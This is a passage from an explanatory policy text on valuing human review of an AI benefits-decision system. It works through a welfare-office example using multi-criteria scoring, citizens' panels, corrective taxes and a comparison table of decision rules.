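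Opponents of a rule can use the same argument. Money spent on compliance cannot be recovered either, so a government could delay an oversight rule until it knows more about the danger. The OECD describes this conflict in climate policy, where both the spending and the warming are irreversible. It also cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value supported more conservation but mattered much less than how the researchers valued the forests.

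### Scores and citizens' panels

Multi-criteria analysis lets officials compare options on several criteria. They score each option from 0 to 100 on every criterion, decide how much weight each criterion deserves, and add up the weighted scores. Britain's Committee on Radioactive Waste Management used this method and consulted citizens' panels before it recommended deep burial of nuclear waste in 2006.

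The welfare office could use cost, accuracy and control as criteria. The cost and accuracy scores follow from the first table, while the control scores are a judgement about how quickly the office could take its work back.

| Option | Cost | Accuracy | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewers | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Review on request | 90 | 30 | 40 |
| Review of every refusal | 70 | 100 | 70 |
| Review of every decision | 0 | 100 | 100 |

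Different weights make each of the four options the winner.

| Weights for cost, accuracy and control (%) | No reviewers | On request | Every refusal | Every decision | Implied value of full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 5, 5 | **90** | 84.5 | 71.5 | 10 | £0.7 million a year |
| 75, 10, 15 | 75 | **76.5** | 73 | 25 | £2.4 million a year |
| 40, 40, 20 | 40 | 56 | **82** | 60 | £6 million a year |
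| 10, 10, 80 | 10 | 44 | 73 | **90** | £96 million a year |

The last column shows that scoring still sets a price when cost is one of the criteria. Moving from 0 to 100 on cost is worth £12 million a year. With weights of 75 for cost and 15 for control, moving from 0 to 100 on control is worth 15/75 of that, or £2.4 million. Officials who would refuse to name a price may set one through the weights without noticing.

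Scores can also change for poor reasons. Suppose someone adds a fifth option, two reviewers for every decision, which costs £24 million a year and does no better than one reviewer on accuracy or control. The cost scale now runs to £24 million, so review on request scores 95 for cost and review of every refusal scores 85. With the second set of weights, their totals become 80.25 and 84.25, so review of every refusal replaces review on request as the winner. Adding an option that nobody wanted changed the result because the cost scale doubled while the weights stayed the same. Careful analysts ask people how much a move from the worst to the best score matters on each scale, and ask again whenever the scale changes.

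The office could let residents set the weights. It would choose perhaps 30 people at random, making sure some had claimed benefits, and give them several days to hear evidence and question officials. Unlike respondents to a willingness-to-pay survey, members would have equal influence whatever their income and would have to justify their views to each other.

But the office must still decide how to combine their answers. Suppose 16 members choose weights of 75, 10 and 15, and the other 14 choose 10, 10 and 80. A majority vote selects review on request. Averaging the weights gives about 45, 10 and 45. Review of every refusal then wins with 73 points, although neither group ranks it first. That may be a fair compromise, but whoever picked the method helped decide the result. Officials also choose the options, the criteria and the expert witnesses.

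### Taxes on AI harms

A tax lets each organisation decide whether to avoid a harm or pay for it. If the welfare office were taxed £50 for each refusal that nobody could overturn, it would owe £1.5 million a year if it had no reviewers. Offering review on request would remove the tax and cost £1.2 million, so the office would keep its 24 reviewers. At £30 a refusal, the tax would be only £0.9 million, so the office would pay it instead. The tax would change what the office does only if it were above £40 a refusal.

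In the usual theory, the rate of a corrective tax should equal the harm that one more unit of the activity does to other people, so a government has to price the harm first. It could avoid this by choosing the result it wants and adjusting the rate until it reaches that result, but then it would need a standard.

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, think taxes could work well for some of AI's effects, such as data centres' use of electricity and water, which utilities already meter. They consider discrimination and loss of privacy poor candidates, partly because a tax can't approximate some losses without trivialising them. They also argue that pricing some harms to rights may be wrong in principle, because it suggests that a certain amount of violation is acceptable to anyone who pays. If the welfare office paid a tax of £30 on every refusal, it would have done nothing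 illegal, and 4,000 wrongly refused families would still have nobody to appeal to. The money would go to the Treasury, and if the office is publicly funded, the tax may only move money from one government account to another.

This objection is much weaker against a tax that pays for oversight. Faivre and Cen list funding regulators as one of the main purposes of taxing AI, along with correcting harmful behaviour and sharing out AI's gains and costs. A charge of £12 on each of the office's 100,000 AI decisions would raise the £1.2 million needed for review on request. The rate is based on the cost of the reviewers, so nobody has to put a value on a right, though somebody does have to decide how many reviewers to fund. Paying the charge does not excuse the office from providing a remedy.

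### Where the rules agree

The results below use the figures in the examples.

| Rule | What the office keeps | Who judges what control is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of at most 1% wrong refusals | Review of every refusal | Legislators, and officials who interpret the law |
| Feasibility standard | Review of every decision | Legislators, and whoever decides what is affordable |
| Right to an effective remedy | At least review on request | Judges |
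| Maximin | Review of every decision | Whoever lists and ranks the worst outcomes |
| Safe minimum standard | Review on request | Whoever decides which costs are intolerable |
| Option value | Review of every refusal for five years | The office, when it decides again |
| Scoring | Any of the four options | Officials or citizens who set the weights |
| Tax of £50 per refusal that nobody can overturn | Review on request | Whoever sets the rate |

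Only scoring with a very heavy weight on cost leaves the office without reviewers. Option value and the tax would do the same with different inputs, as would an error standard if the software became accurate enough. The other methods lead to keeping some reviewers partly because the smallest team is cheap. If review on request cost £10 million a year, the safe minimum standard might no longer support it, and the office would pay the £1.5 million tax instead. A judge who treated the remedy as an absolute right would still require review, while one who applied the proportionality test might hesitate.

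The rules differ much more on how many reviewers to keep, and the choice between 24 and 235 makes a difference of £10.8 million a year. A government could combine the rules. A right would guarantee every claimant some remedy, a safe minimum standard would preserve the office's skills, and a vote or a panel would decide on any further review. The government would still have to say what each part is for, because a team large enough to hear appeals may be too small to run the office if the system fails.
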